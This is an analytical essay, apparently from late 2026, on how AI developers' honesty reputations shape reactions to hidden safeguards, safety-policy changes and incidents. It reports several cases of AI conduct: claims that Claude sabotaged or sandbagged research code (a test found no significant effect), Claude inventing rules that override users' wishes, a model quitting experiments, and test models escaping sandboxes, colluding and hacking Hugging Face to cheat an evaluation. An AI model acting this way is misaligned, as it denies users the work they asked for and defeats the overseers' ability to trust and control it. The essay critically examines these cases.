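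A developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image generators, one built with Claude's help and the other with Google's Gemini Neon. Claude's version produced worse pictures after 24,000 training steps than Gemini's did after 4,000. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), an audit of the code found that Claude had ignored an explicit instruction, recalculated the same text data at every step, and repeated part of the training process four to six times per step.

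Faults like these could easily explain a slow and disappointing training run, but they don't show that anyone intended them. Ordinary bugs waste computing time in the same way, and a single comparison cannot distinguish sabotage from bad luck. Astropulse later said that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched", relying on an audit by Gemini Neon, a competitor's model. Removing Claude's changes made one system 1.6 times faster, which does suggest that the code was poor.

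Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, tried something closer to a controlled test. Du told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. The first results suggested sabotage. Claude took 42% longer, and 25% fewer of its programs ran faster than the standard version. Other researchers then pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds. When Du corrected this and expanded the test to 36 tasks, the gap in quality shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. Claude had also written about a quarter more code when told that nobody would check, which doesn't suggest less effort. The result doesn't rule out a small effect or one with a different trigger, but it removed the best quantitative evidence for sabotage.

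Some developers accused Claude of sabotage and took its apology as a confession. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, explained that such an apology proves very little, because models learn to go along with what people tell them. After a long and disappointing conversation, a model will almost always apologise, even for a choice that was right.

Jake Kozloski, who founded the dating company Keeper.AI, said that Claude had secretly added rules that overrode users' stated preferences about skin colour, and had deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. These accusations are harder to attribute to a bug. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic suggested that some of the reports reflected "overcaution", in which Claude invents rules during a long task and follows them too rigidly. Arbus said this also happened in Anthropic's own work and with models whose research abilities the company had not limited,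 and advised users to have Claude review and delete such rules. His explanation involves no malice, but if it is right, a paying customer's product can still end up following rules that the customer never chose.

Arbus denied the central charge, writing that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work" and that Anthropic does not lower the quality of its answers about AI research. Arbus acknowledged that the company had done so for two days in June and called that "a mistake".

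When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, however, it announced that it had held back their progress in the skills that most directly speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the company as saying that both models perform "at about the level of Opus 5.5" in these areas. The limit is public and applies to every user, so Anthropic is not secretly deciding whose work to weaken. But because the model just has less skill, users see no notice when they run into the limit, and someone who missed the announcement might well suspect sabotage. Unreliability could raise the same suspicion. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own system card, Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

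Nobody has shown that Anthropic was secretly weakening research work in November. The company has acknowledged the hidden limit in June, the announced limits on its newer models, and a tendency to cling to self-made rules. Faisal notes that neither side had produced the raw responses from Claude's servers. These would help because they record visible refusals, but they would not show a hidden safeguard. Only Anthropic's internal records, or an outsider with access to its systems, could settle the matter completely.

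Anthropic's conduct in June makes its denial less credible, because it showed that the company was able and willing to weaken answers invisibly. But Anthropic told the public about the practice on the first day, which a company planning a secret campaign against researchers would hardly have done. The revised card added to the confusion. Faisal calls a circulating excerpt about invisible interventions "unverified", although it closely matches the passage that Anthropic published in June and then replaced.

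### Who enforced the norm?

The promise in the June case was weak by the four-part test. Anthropic had never said that all its safeguards would be visible, so critics had to base their complaint on an incomplete list it had published and on the instruction in Claude's constitution not to underperform deceptively. Whether the hidden limit could also have been unlawful is a question of consumer law.

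Outsiders learned of the problem only because Anthropic disclosed it. In the earlier inequality, disclosure raised *p*, the chance that someone notices, from almost nothing to near certainty. Researchers and developers then acted without the backing of a court or regulator. They could embarrass the company and take their work elsewhere, and some were already avoiding the model for anything close to AI research.

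Nobody has quantified that sanction, but a small one may have been enough. Anthropic could satisfy the main complaint by showing a notice and accepting more false positives, while keeping the restriction it cared about. Willison wanted it to drop the limit on AI research, and Howard proposed that it stop using its best model for its own frontier work, but Anthropic made neither of these larger concessions.

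Anthropic also remained the only party able to check whether it was secretly altering answers. Forethought wants developers to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions of this kind, to let employees report violations, and later to accept outside verification. Anthropic has partly done this by writing in the system card for Opus 5.5, which Faisal quotes, that its blocking safeguards "do not covertly change model responses". This promise is much more specific than any it had made before June, and the original Fable 5 limit would have broken it. But it covers only safeguards that block requests, and customers still cannot independently verify that Anthropic is keeping it.

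## Does a reputation for honesty make the public reaction harsher or milder?

Anthropic had built much of its reputation on honesty before it hid a safeguard in Fable 5. Researchers who study reputation disagree about whether the public reacts more harshly or more mildly when a company with such a reputation misbehaves.

Under the buffer hypothesis, a good reputation protects the company, because people who already trust it assume that a bad act was an accident or had a decent reason behind it, and they expect the company to put things right. Under the expectation hypothesis, a good reputation makes the reaction harsher, because people expected better. If the act also contradicts values the company has proclaimed, people may give the company extra blame for the contradiction itself, which is called a hypocrisy penalty.

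A "harsher" reaction can mean a larger loss of trust or a lower level of trust afterward, and people who use different meanings can easily talk past each other. Suppose the public's trust in an admired developer falls from 80 to 50 on a 100-point scale after a scandal, while trust in a less admired rival falls from 40 to 30 after the same scandal. The admired developer has lost three times as much trust but is still the more trusted of the two, so its reputation seems to have hurt it by the first measure and helped it by the second.

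### Why people blame hypocrites

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known explanation of the hypocrisy penalty. It proposes that condemning bad behaviour also signals that the critic behaves well, so listeners infer that someone who criticises cheats does not cheat. If they learn that the critic cheats too, they feel deceived and blame the critic for the deception as well as the cheating.

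The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes an online study in which 619 people read about characters who might have done something wrong, such as cheating on a take-home exam. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they had no direct information about what that character did. In another study, condemning the behaviour improved a character's standing more than saying outright "I don't do that".

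The researchers then revealed the wrongdoing. Participants read about someone who illegally downloaded music, and they thought less of this person for having condemned downloading than for having flatly denied doing it. Hypocrites were therefore judged more harshly than liars. This is odd if people object to inconsistency, since a liar's words and deeds clash just as badly, but it makes sense if condemnation is the more convincing signal and therefore the more effective deception.

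The last study matters most for companies. It introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn a behaviour but admit that they sometimes do it themselves. Their words and actions still conflict, but they mislead nobody. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In this experiment, at least, people who admitted the behaviour were blamed for it but not for hypocrisy.

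The participants were judging imaginary strangers in short stories and had nothing at stake. But the theory predicts that an AI developer that criticises its rivals' safety practices should gain more moral credit than one that merely praises its own, and should be judged more harshly if it later turns out to do the same things. Anthropic made some criticism of this kind in the Fable 5 system card, where it justified the hidden limit partly by pointing to rivals whose safeguards might be inadequate.

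The theory also suggests that the timing of an admission matters. The honest hypocrites admitted their failing before anyone caught them. Anthropic's case is less clear because it disclosed the hidden limit at launch, but where few customers would look, and apologised only after the criticism had begun. Jordan and colleagues did not test late apologies.

Candour can also reduce trust. Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) compared people who said that lying is never acceptable, and then lied, with people who said that lying is sometimes acceptable and behaved accordingly. Participants trusted the second group less, even though they were consistent and more realistic. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert writes that hypocrisy has costs but admitting to moral nuance "is even worse". Listeners seem to treat an absolute stance as a sign of how someone will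 behave in future, even after that person has broken it.

This finding is compatible with the study on honest hypocrites because the two admissions are different. An honest hypocrite admits doing something they still consider wrong, while Huppert's nuanced speaker says the act is sometimes right. A developer that wrote "we should never hide a safeguard, and last month we did" would be an honest hypocrite. One that wrote "we will hide safeguards when we judge it necessary" would be taking the nuanced position, and might well lose more trust than a rival that promised never to hide them and then did. That gives developers a bad incentive, because the public rewards an absolute promise when a company makes it and may keep rewarding it for some time after the company breaks it.

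### What happened to companies that let people down

Customers may not judge companies as they judge a cheating classmate. *When Good Brands Do Bad* (2004) is the closest thing to a direct experiment. Aaker, Fournier and Brasel invented an online photo service called Captura and let people use it for two months. Participants believed they were testing a real company before its launch.

Half of them saw a "sincere" Captura, with soft colours, family picnics and a St Bernard as its logo. The other half saw an "exciting" one, with bright colours, rock climbing and a leaping Dalmatian. The service was otherwise the same. On day 45, Captura told half the people in each group that an employee had accidentally erased their online photo album. Three days later it restored the photos and apologised again. The researchers surveyed everyone three times, first on day 22, then shortly after the mistake,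 and finally six days after the photos came back.

On day 22 people felt about equally attached to the two brands. These are the average scores at the end, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Final survey | Sincere, no mistake | Sincere, mistake | Exciting, no mistake | Exciting, mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the brand | 4.35 | 2.22 | 1.58 | 3.00 |
| Feeling of mutual understanding | 5.44 | 2.67 | 2.83 | 4.49 |
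| Satisfaction | 5.69 | 3.31 | 3.58 | 4.36 |
| Connection with one's own identity | 4.58 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 3.93 |

The sincere brand did much better than the exciting one when nothing went wrong, but the mistake wiped out that advantage. Participants who had lost their photos scored the sincere brand lower on every measure than those who had lost nothing, even after getting the photos back. On commitment and satisfaction the gap was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this sort. The mistake didn't hurt the exciting brand, which scored significantly higher on three of the four measures than it did without a mistake, perhaps because the recovery gave people their first real evidence that it was dependable.

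This supports the expectation hypothesis if "harsher" means a bigger fall. It is less clear that the sincere brand ended up with lower scores than the exciting one. Among people who had lost their photos, the sincere brand scored significantly lower on mutual understanding and identity, but the differences in commitment and satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Of 100 people invited, 48 finished the study, and the main analysis used the 40 who completed all three surveys, ten in each group. In samples that small, statistically significant effects tend to be exaggerated. The participants were 21 years old on average. The study's measure of sincerity also covered being wholesome, sentimental and family-oriented, so a brand could score well without any particular reputation for telling the truth. The study tested a careless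 mistake, the accidental erasure of someone's photos, whereas Anthropic hid its safeguard on purpose. Aaker and colleagues also concede that low scores on some measures may lead readers to doubt whether people formed a relationship with Captura at all.

Evidence from a real market supports the same conclusion. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) tested the two hypotheses against each other using US car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled cars. Unlike Captura's users, the buyers were spending their own money. But the researchers couldn't assign reputations at random, and a recall by an admired carmaker may simply attract more press.

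They also found that the penalty was milder for carmakers that had few equally reputable rivals, since disappointed buyers had few comparable alternatives, and for carmakers with a focused identity, such as specialists. Both conditions could plausibly protect an AI developer known for caring about safety. A disappointed customer who leaves will find few other developers that make the same claim, and may have to settle for one that promised less.

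The reaction also depends on which reputation people have in mind. Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that a product's reputation and its maker's reputation can have opposite effects. Earlier researchers had mostly treated the two as one. An AI developer also has both kinds of reputation. Many programmers admire Claude as a coding tool without having any view of Anthropic's ethics, and a scandal about honesty might hardly affect them.

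Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) studied something closer to broken promises in *Corporate Hypocrisy*. They told people what a company had said about its social responsibility and what it had done, and varied the order. When the two conflicted, people thought the company more hypocritical in either order, but more so when the statement came first. The effect could be strong enough that making the statement did more harm than good.

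The order effect fits Jordan and colleagues' theory, since a statement made before the conduct has time to mislead people. This is a problem for AI developers, because safety frameworks are meant to be published before the conduct they describe. A developer that publishes early and in detail gives critics more to quote.

People can also see hypocrisy where nobody meant to deceive. In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs distinguish impressions of hypocrisy that come from deceptive practices from those that come from merely inconsistent behaviour. A developer that announces it is loosening its safety framework can look hypocritical only through inconsistency. The hidden limit on Fable 5 could make Anthropic look hypocritical in both ways, because it misled users and clashed with the constitution the company had written for Claude.

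### When a good name still helps

The buffer hypothesis has some support too, mainly from cases where the failing had little to do with what the company was admired for. Janney and Gove (2011), in *Reputation and Corporate Social Responsibility Aberrations, Trends, and Hypocrisy*, examined how investors reacted when US companies disclosed their part in the stock option backdating scandal of the 2000s. These companies had falsified the dates on executives' options to buy shares so that the options were worth more. A general record of social responsibility partly protected a company's share price. Companies known for good corporate governance fared worse, because backdating was a failure of governance and investors could see it as hypocrisy.

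That result reconciles much of the other evidence. When a carmaker known for quality issues a recall, it has failed at what it is known for. In the studies by Jordan and colleagues, the hypocrites did what they had condemned. *Feeling Attached to Symbolic Brands within the Context of Brand Transgressions* generalizes this idea, proposing that devoted customers usually discount bad news about a brand or blame it on something else, but react more angrily than anyone if the news undermines the reason for their devotion. The proposal is theoretical, and the Captura experiment fits it only loosely, because losing an album contradicts a promise of reliability more than it contradicts warmth.

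For AI, this would mean that a developer known for honesty gets the benefit of the doubt over an outage or a buggy release, but very little of it over concealment. The sabotage allegations of November 2026 hint that after one episode of real concealment, people may stop treating ordinary faults as ordinary, so that a reputation for honesty no longer protects the developer even when it should.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have tested any of this directly on AI companies. Pollsters regularly ask whether people trust the industry or want it to slow down, but their questions cannot show how a developer's reputation changes the reaction to a particular act. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by giving everyone the same account of a hidden safeguard, telling a random half that the developer was known for its honesty, and measuring trust before and after. A third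 group could learn that the developer had admitted the practice in its launch announcement. The researchers would need about 175 people in each group, compared with Captura's ten, to have a good chance of detecting a modest difference between two groups (0.3 standard deviations).

The reaction to Fable 5 is a poor substitute for this experiment. No developer with a reputation for secrecy did the same thing in the same week, so there is nothing to compare it with. Much of the anger also came from people who build AI systems for a living, who had practical reasons to be angry no matter which developer had hidden the limit.

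### Judging Anthropic by its own ideals

Some critics base their case mainly on comparing a developer's words with its conduct. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under the username So8res (2026), Nate Soares argues that Anthropic is not behaving sensibly given its own leaders' view of the world. Soares co-wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

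Soares notes that the heads of AI companies often say superintelligent machines may well destroy humanity. They justify building the technology anyway on the grounds that they cannot stop the race and can run it more safely than their competitors. Without claiming to know whether that is moral, Soares argues that anyone who builds it for this reason takes on a greater duty to "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". He argues that Anthropic has not done so.

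Soares also accuses Anthropic of evasive communication. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high".

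Under the four-part test for promises, most of this criticism could not be enforced anywhere, because Anthropic never promised to do everything in its power to change the circumstances, and nobody could say exactly when it had failed to do so. But whether Amodei described Coxon's views accurately in the interview is a question of fact, and a company that asks people to trust its honesty has little reason to object when they check.

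Amodei had already answered a similar charge in October, when the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things that he thought did not fit Anthropic's image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei welcomed scrutiny and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". He accepted that Anthropic had handled some of the nine badly, including a letter to Congress that blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, a claim the company later walked back. But he rejected the overall picture. He argued that much of the list followed from the company's years-old strategy of trying to raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and that Anthropic has far more influence if it is at the frontier.

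He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business, such as supporting SB 53 when backing AI regulation was politically risky and putting strict biological safeguards on its models. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's examples.

Amodei is, in effect, asking for the buffer. The sacrifices he lists are good evidence that Anthropic means some of what it says, since an insincere company would have avoided them. They don't show that a particular statement was accurate, and supporting a state law doesn't correct a misleading letter to Congress. They also don't refute Soares's main argument, because a company can make real sacrifices and still do much less than its leaders' beliefs would require. Mowshowitz takes roughly this view, that Anthropic may be the best company available and still fall well short of what the situation demands.

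Others think it is a mistake to single out Anthropic. *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* expresses regret for having done so. Its author used to criticise the company much as Soares does, pointing out that Amodei put the risk of human extinction at around 25% and was working to build superintelligence regardless. The essay argues that people who are determined to make AI more capable should do it at Anthropic, because it has a better safety culture than its rivals and makes real sacrifices to show that it cares.

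Former insiders can react both more mildly and more harshly. Shaya Zarkesh, who quit Anthropic about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), still believes that the company was founded on a sincere premise and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But Zarkesh worries that when people believe their company is likelier than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and compromises on safety that protect its lead become easier to justify. Zarkesh therefore gives Anthropic the benefit of the doubt about its motives but judges its conduct all the more severely. A survey that asked only "do you trust Anthropic?" would not capture this combination.

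Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, never had that trust in Anthropic. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that when Anthropic changed its safety policy, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. People who never believed a company's claims aren't disappointed when it changes course, but they also have no goodwill that would soften their reaction.

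Critics can also judge Anthropic without referring to its ideals, and such criticism would be just as strong if the company had never stated its values. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, begins with several arguments in the company's favour, including that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 then infers Anthropic's strategy from its actions, and argues that racing to build the most capable AI it can control is deeply flawed because the company probably won't have enough of a lead left to make that AI safe.

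Judging a company by its own words is fair when the question is whether those words were true, but it is a bad way to decide which developer is the most dangerous, because a company that never claimed to care escapes criticism. A developer whose leaders dismissed the risk of extinction altogether would pass Soares's test for consistency without effort.

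## Do developers get different reactions for similar conduct?

Anthropic apologised within a day for hiding the limit on Fable 5. OpenAI had twice moved users to a different model without clearly telling them, in September 2025 and February 2026, and kept the practice both times. Anthropic, which has the reputation for honesty, seems to have been held to a harsher standard, but the three cases also differ in ways that would probably have produced different reactions whichever company was responsible. The changes both companies made to their safety frameworks also differ in such ways, as do the incidents of summer 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments.

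### Switching models without clear notice

OpenAI gave some warning of the 2025 change. On 2 September, its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) told users that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those where a person shows signs of acute distress, to its reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before answering. It would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

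Later that month, subscribers noticed ChatGPT switching models in conversations that had nothing to do with a crisis. The Decoder describes tests in which a user called Lex found that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional messages, and questions about the model's own character, to a stricter model without notifying anyone. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system reacted to individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025), a much wider category than acute distress. He added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

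Many paying users were furious, and they could not turn the routing off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers". In a forum post, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*, another subscriber accused OpenAI of deception but mentioned that the label "GPT-5" was visible under the replies, so at least some people could check which model had answered. According to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, many other users and experts welcomed the new safety features. OpenAI kept the routing and gave itself 120 days to improve it.

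The February case affected programmers. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) disclosed that some high-risk traffic would go to a less capable model, and OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that developers doing security work "may be impacted". OpenAI's help page *Cyber Safety* named the weaker model as GPT-5.2 and admitted that the notices telling users about a switch were unfinished. Only a test version of one Codex program showed them, and OpenAI promised to add them to the others within days. The checks also applied to whole accounts at first, so a programmer could lose the newer model for unrelated work.

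OpenAI expected its monitoring system to make mistakes, because it had tuned the system to catch as much dangerous activity as possible. In a test on deliberately difficult examples, whose results OpenAI published, only 37.1% of flagged user messages and 24.1% of flagged replies belonged in a restricted category. Real traffic would give different rates, and OpenAI did not reroute people over every flag, but it clearly knew that some innocent customers would get the weaker model.

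On 12 February a Pro subscriber noticed that the model had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on logging, found that GPT-5.2 was answering, and posted the evidence on Hacker News in *Ask HN* (2026). A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of taking back access through "false triggers about cybersecurity". Users could regain the model by proving their identity, but the Pro subscriber reported that the problem came back even after doing so. A commenter in another Hacker News thread, started by usefulposter, said that a bug had caused OpenAI to wrongly flag some users and that the company appeared to have fixed it.

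That thread had 14 points and two comments after five hours. One commenter called it "stealing" to reroute a request a customer had paid for. Press coverage of the launch, such as Fortune's (2026), focused on hacking risks and who could have access. No prominent figure in AI seems to have taken up the users' complaint as Dean Ball and Nathan Lambert did with Fable 5.

| | ChatGPT, September 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
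|---|---|---|---|
| What the company did | Sent sensitive messages to a stricter model | Sent suspected hacking work to an older model | Weakened the model's answers |
| Where it disclosed this | Blog post, in narrower terms | System card and help page | System card only |
| How a user could tell | By asking ChatGPT or checking the label | From logs, or a notice in one program | No reliable way |
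| Who complained | Paying consumers | Programmers | AI researchers and policy experts |
| What the company did next | Kept the routing and explained it | Kept the routing and promised notices | Kept the restriction, apologised and made it visible |

The companies differed most clearly in what they wanted users to know. OpenAI intended to tell Codex users about a switch but launched before the notices were ready. Anthropic designed the Fable 5 limit so that users would not know when it applied. The Pro subscriber could prove what had happened the same day, whereas a Fable 5 user would have had only a disappointing answer as evidence. Deliberate concealment is worse than a late notice, and a harsher reaction to it would be reasonable even if the company were unknown.

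The September case is closer to the Fable 5 case, because OpenAI chose to switch models without a notice and Turley defended the arrangement. OpenAI faced an angry reaction, which counts against the idea that the public treats it leniently. But OpenAI could say it was trying to protect vulnerable people, and it was moving them to a model it considered better suited to the conversation, whereas Anthropic was deliberately giving its customers less help.

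The June critics also had more influence, and Anthropic had restricted their own work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* suggests that openly withholding its best model from AI research, or secretly weakening answers on some other subject, would probably have been enough to cause an uproar. Anthropic combined the two by secretly weakening answers on AI research. The people most affected by the February rerouting worked in or near computer security, where special restrictions are easier to justify because attackers can use the same skills.

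Some of the June criticism depended on Anthropic's reputation. Goldman reports that Ball said the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that AI companies use safety hype to justify behaving like monopolists. That complaint would have had much less force against a company that had never promoted itself as safety-focused. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on building an AI scientist, joined the criticism, joking that Claude would now become "a bit dumb" when asked about the AI side of Alzheimer's research.

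But users had other reasons to be angry with Anthropic. Goldman mentions complaints from earlier in 2026 that the company had quietly changed Claude Code for the worse, so for some developers this was a second offence. Fable 5's visible safeguards were also irritating. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to the weaker model.

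In February 2026, the same month as OpenAI, Google may have changed a model without telling users. On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a slower and more powerful mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Google said Deep Think still ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's published safety evaluations applied. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, which suggests that people had already been using a new model. If so, Google left outsiders without the right safety report for that week. But its customers had received something better than they expected, so they had little reason to complain. Relying on users to notice when a model gets worse is therefore a poor way to detect undisclosed changes that matter to safety.

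Officials seem to have stayed out of these disputes. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but because of concerns about foreign access and cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI received permission to release GPT-5.6 to the public in July after making changes that Altman did not describe. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 when the government stepped in, while OpenAI settled its differences with officials before the public launch. The difference in treatment is therefore weak evidence of how officials regard either company's honesty.

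### Loosening a safety framework

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with rules that would have required them to stop development under some conditions, whatever their rivals were doing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In its framework of December 2023, OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Both companies later changed their rules to allow for competition.

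In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued in version 3.0 of the policy that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

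Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change partly on grounds of honesty. According to Gallagher, he said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Staff who found that a model had crossed a threshold might, in effect, be telling their employer to stop while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had judged unreasonably under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave TIME a more commercial reason, saying Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

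Karnofsky makes a good point that a company's measurements become less trustworthy when it has too much to lose by admitting that it has reached a threshold, and that accurate reports may be worth more than a pause that never happens. But Anthropic could also have addressed this problem by letting an outsider decide whether a model had reached the threshold. Kaplan's explanation is harder to reconcile with the original promise, because a commitment to pause unilaterally matters only when competitors are not pausing.

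Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted something like this in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who pay for enormous training runs, will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. In their view, even a company that starts out caring about safety must then behave like one that cares about profit, or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's decision fits the prediction but doesn't prove their reasoning, because the company's leaders may sincerely have concluded that pausing alone would achieve nothing.

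Both companies announced their changes themselves. Anthropic seems to have had the worse reception, including Heidy Khlaaf's remark about a "veneer of safety". Gallagher's article also covers Google, OpenAI and xAI, so it gives an unusual chance to see how one critic treats several developers. It draws on research by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important of the four, but not the worst.

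The article also describes a much clearer breach by xAI. In August 2025, xAI published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. Anthropic at least rewrote its policy before departing from it. Gallagher still gives Anthropic's case more weight, because it shows that nothing in current law stops a company from weakening its own commitments. That is a sensible reason to pay more attention to Anthropic, but it doesn't imply that Anthropic behaved worse, and readers who see one company criticised more often may assume that it did.

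The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic also differed. OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards later, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise immediately. OpenAI's clause is closer to one that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. In a footnote to an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

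That footnote appears to have attracted less comment than either of the later changes. Anthropic already had a strong reputation for safety in 2024, so its reputation can't explain why people reacted more to the end of the pause commitment than to the footnote. More likely, people cared about the pause because it was the best-known part of the policy, and few of them read footnotes.

The timing differed as well. When Anthropic dropped its commitment, it was in a public dispute with the US Department of Defense, and reporters were already asking how far it would stick to its principles. OpenAI published its clause the day after it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so its critics' attention was split between two complaints that week. No regulator appears to have acted over either framework.

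### Models that left their test environments

In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped a secure test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed this itself. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the models were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

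California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but OpenAI could not be sure it would stay private, because Hugging Face might have disclosed it first. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. At a security conference in Las Vegas that month, OpenAI staff added that the models had worked together through messaging boards without human involvement. The Next Web describes a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents before the attack on Hugging Face.

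OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that kind. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, to models still in training or testing. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. But he called OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while opposing sensible rules.

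Others suspected OpenAI's motives. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that the company could tell everyone how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. A Google DeepMind employee who spoke to Dixit took the escapes more seriously, as a wake-up call to secure training environments. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules might create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring, though he accepted that the rules might be necessary. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research, which makes Dixit's explanation look incomplete. But Kimura's concern was that OpenAI could bear such costs more easily than its competitors.

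OpenAI seems to have received more attention for these disclosures than Anthropic, even though Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety. This suggests that such a reputation does not always make the reaction harsher. OpenAI was the first to report an escape, and its models had broken into a well-known company whose chief executive then campaigned on the issue. By the time Anthropic and Meta came forward, readers already knew that such things could happen. Nobody has published a common scale for comparing the harm in the three cases, so it is impossible to say whether each company got the reaction it deserved.

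Anthropic ran into more trouble over how it explained its incidents, in the letter to Congress that it later had to correct. An honest company could have a security failure such as an escape from a test environment, but an inaccurate letter to Congress is a different kind of failure for a company that asks people to believe what it says. A reputation for honesty could plausibly have made the letter more damaging than the hacking.

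The most visible official response was the White House accord of September 2026. Its commitment to watch for models that hack into outside systems applied equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and to signatories that had disclosed no escapes.

### How much does reputation explain?

Reputation probably explains some of these differences, but much less than comparing headlines would suggest. It shaped what people said about Anthropic. Ball's remark about safety hype depended on it, and Gallagher warned that if the most safety-conscious company minimises its commitments, the rest of the industry will follow. It is much harder to show that reputation made people angrier. Critics suspected both companies of using safety to protect their business. Lambert, in Interconnects, saw "market entrenchment" in the hidden limit, and Kimura saw a moat in OpenAI's proposals. OpenAI's customers were also furious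 in September 2025, even though they had not thought of the company as unusually honest.

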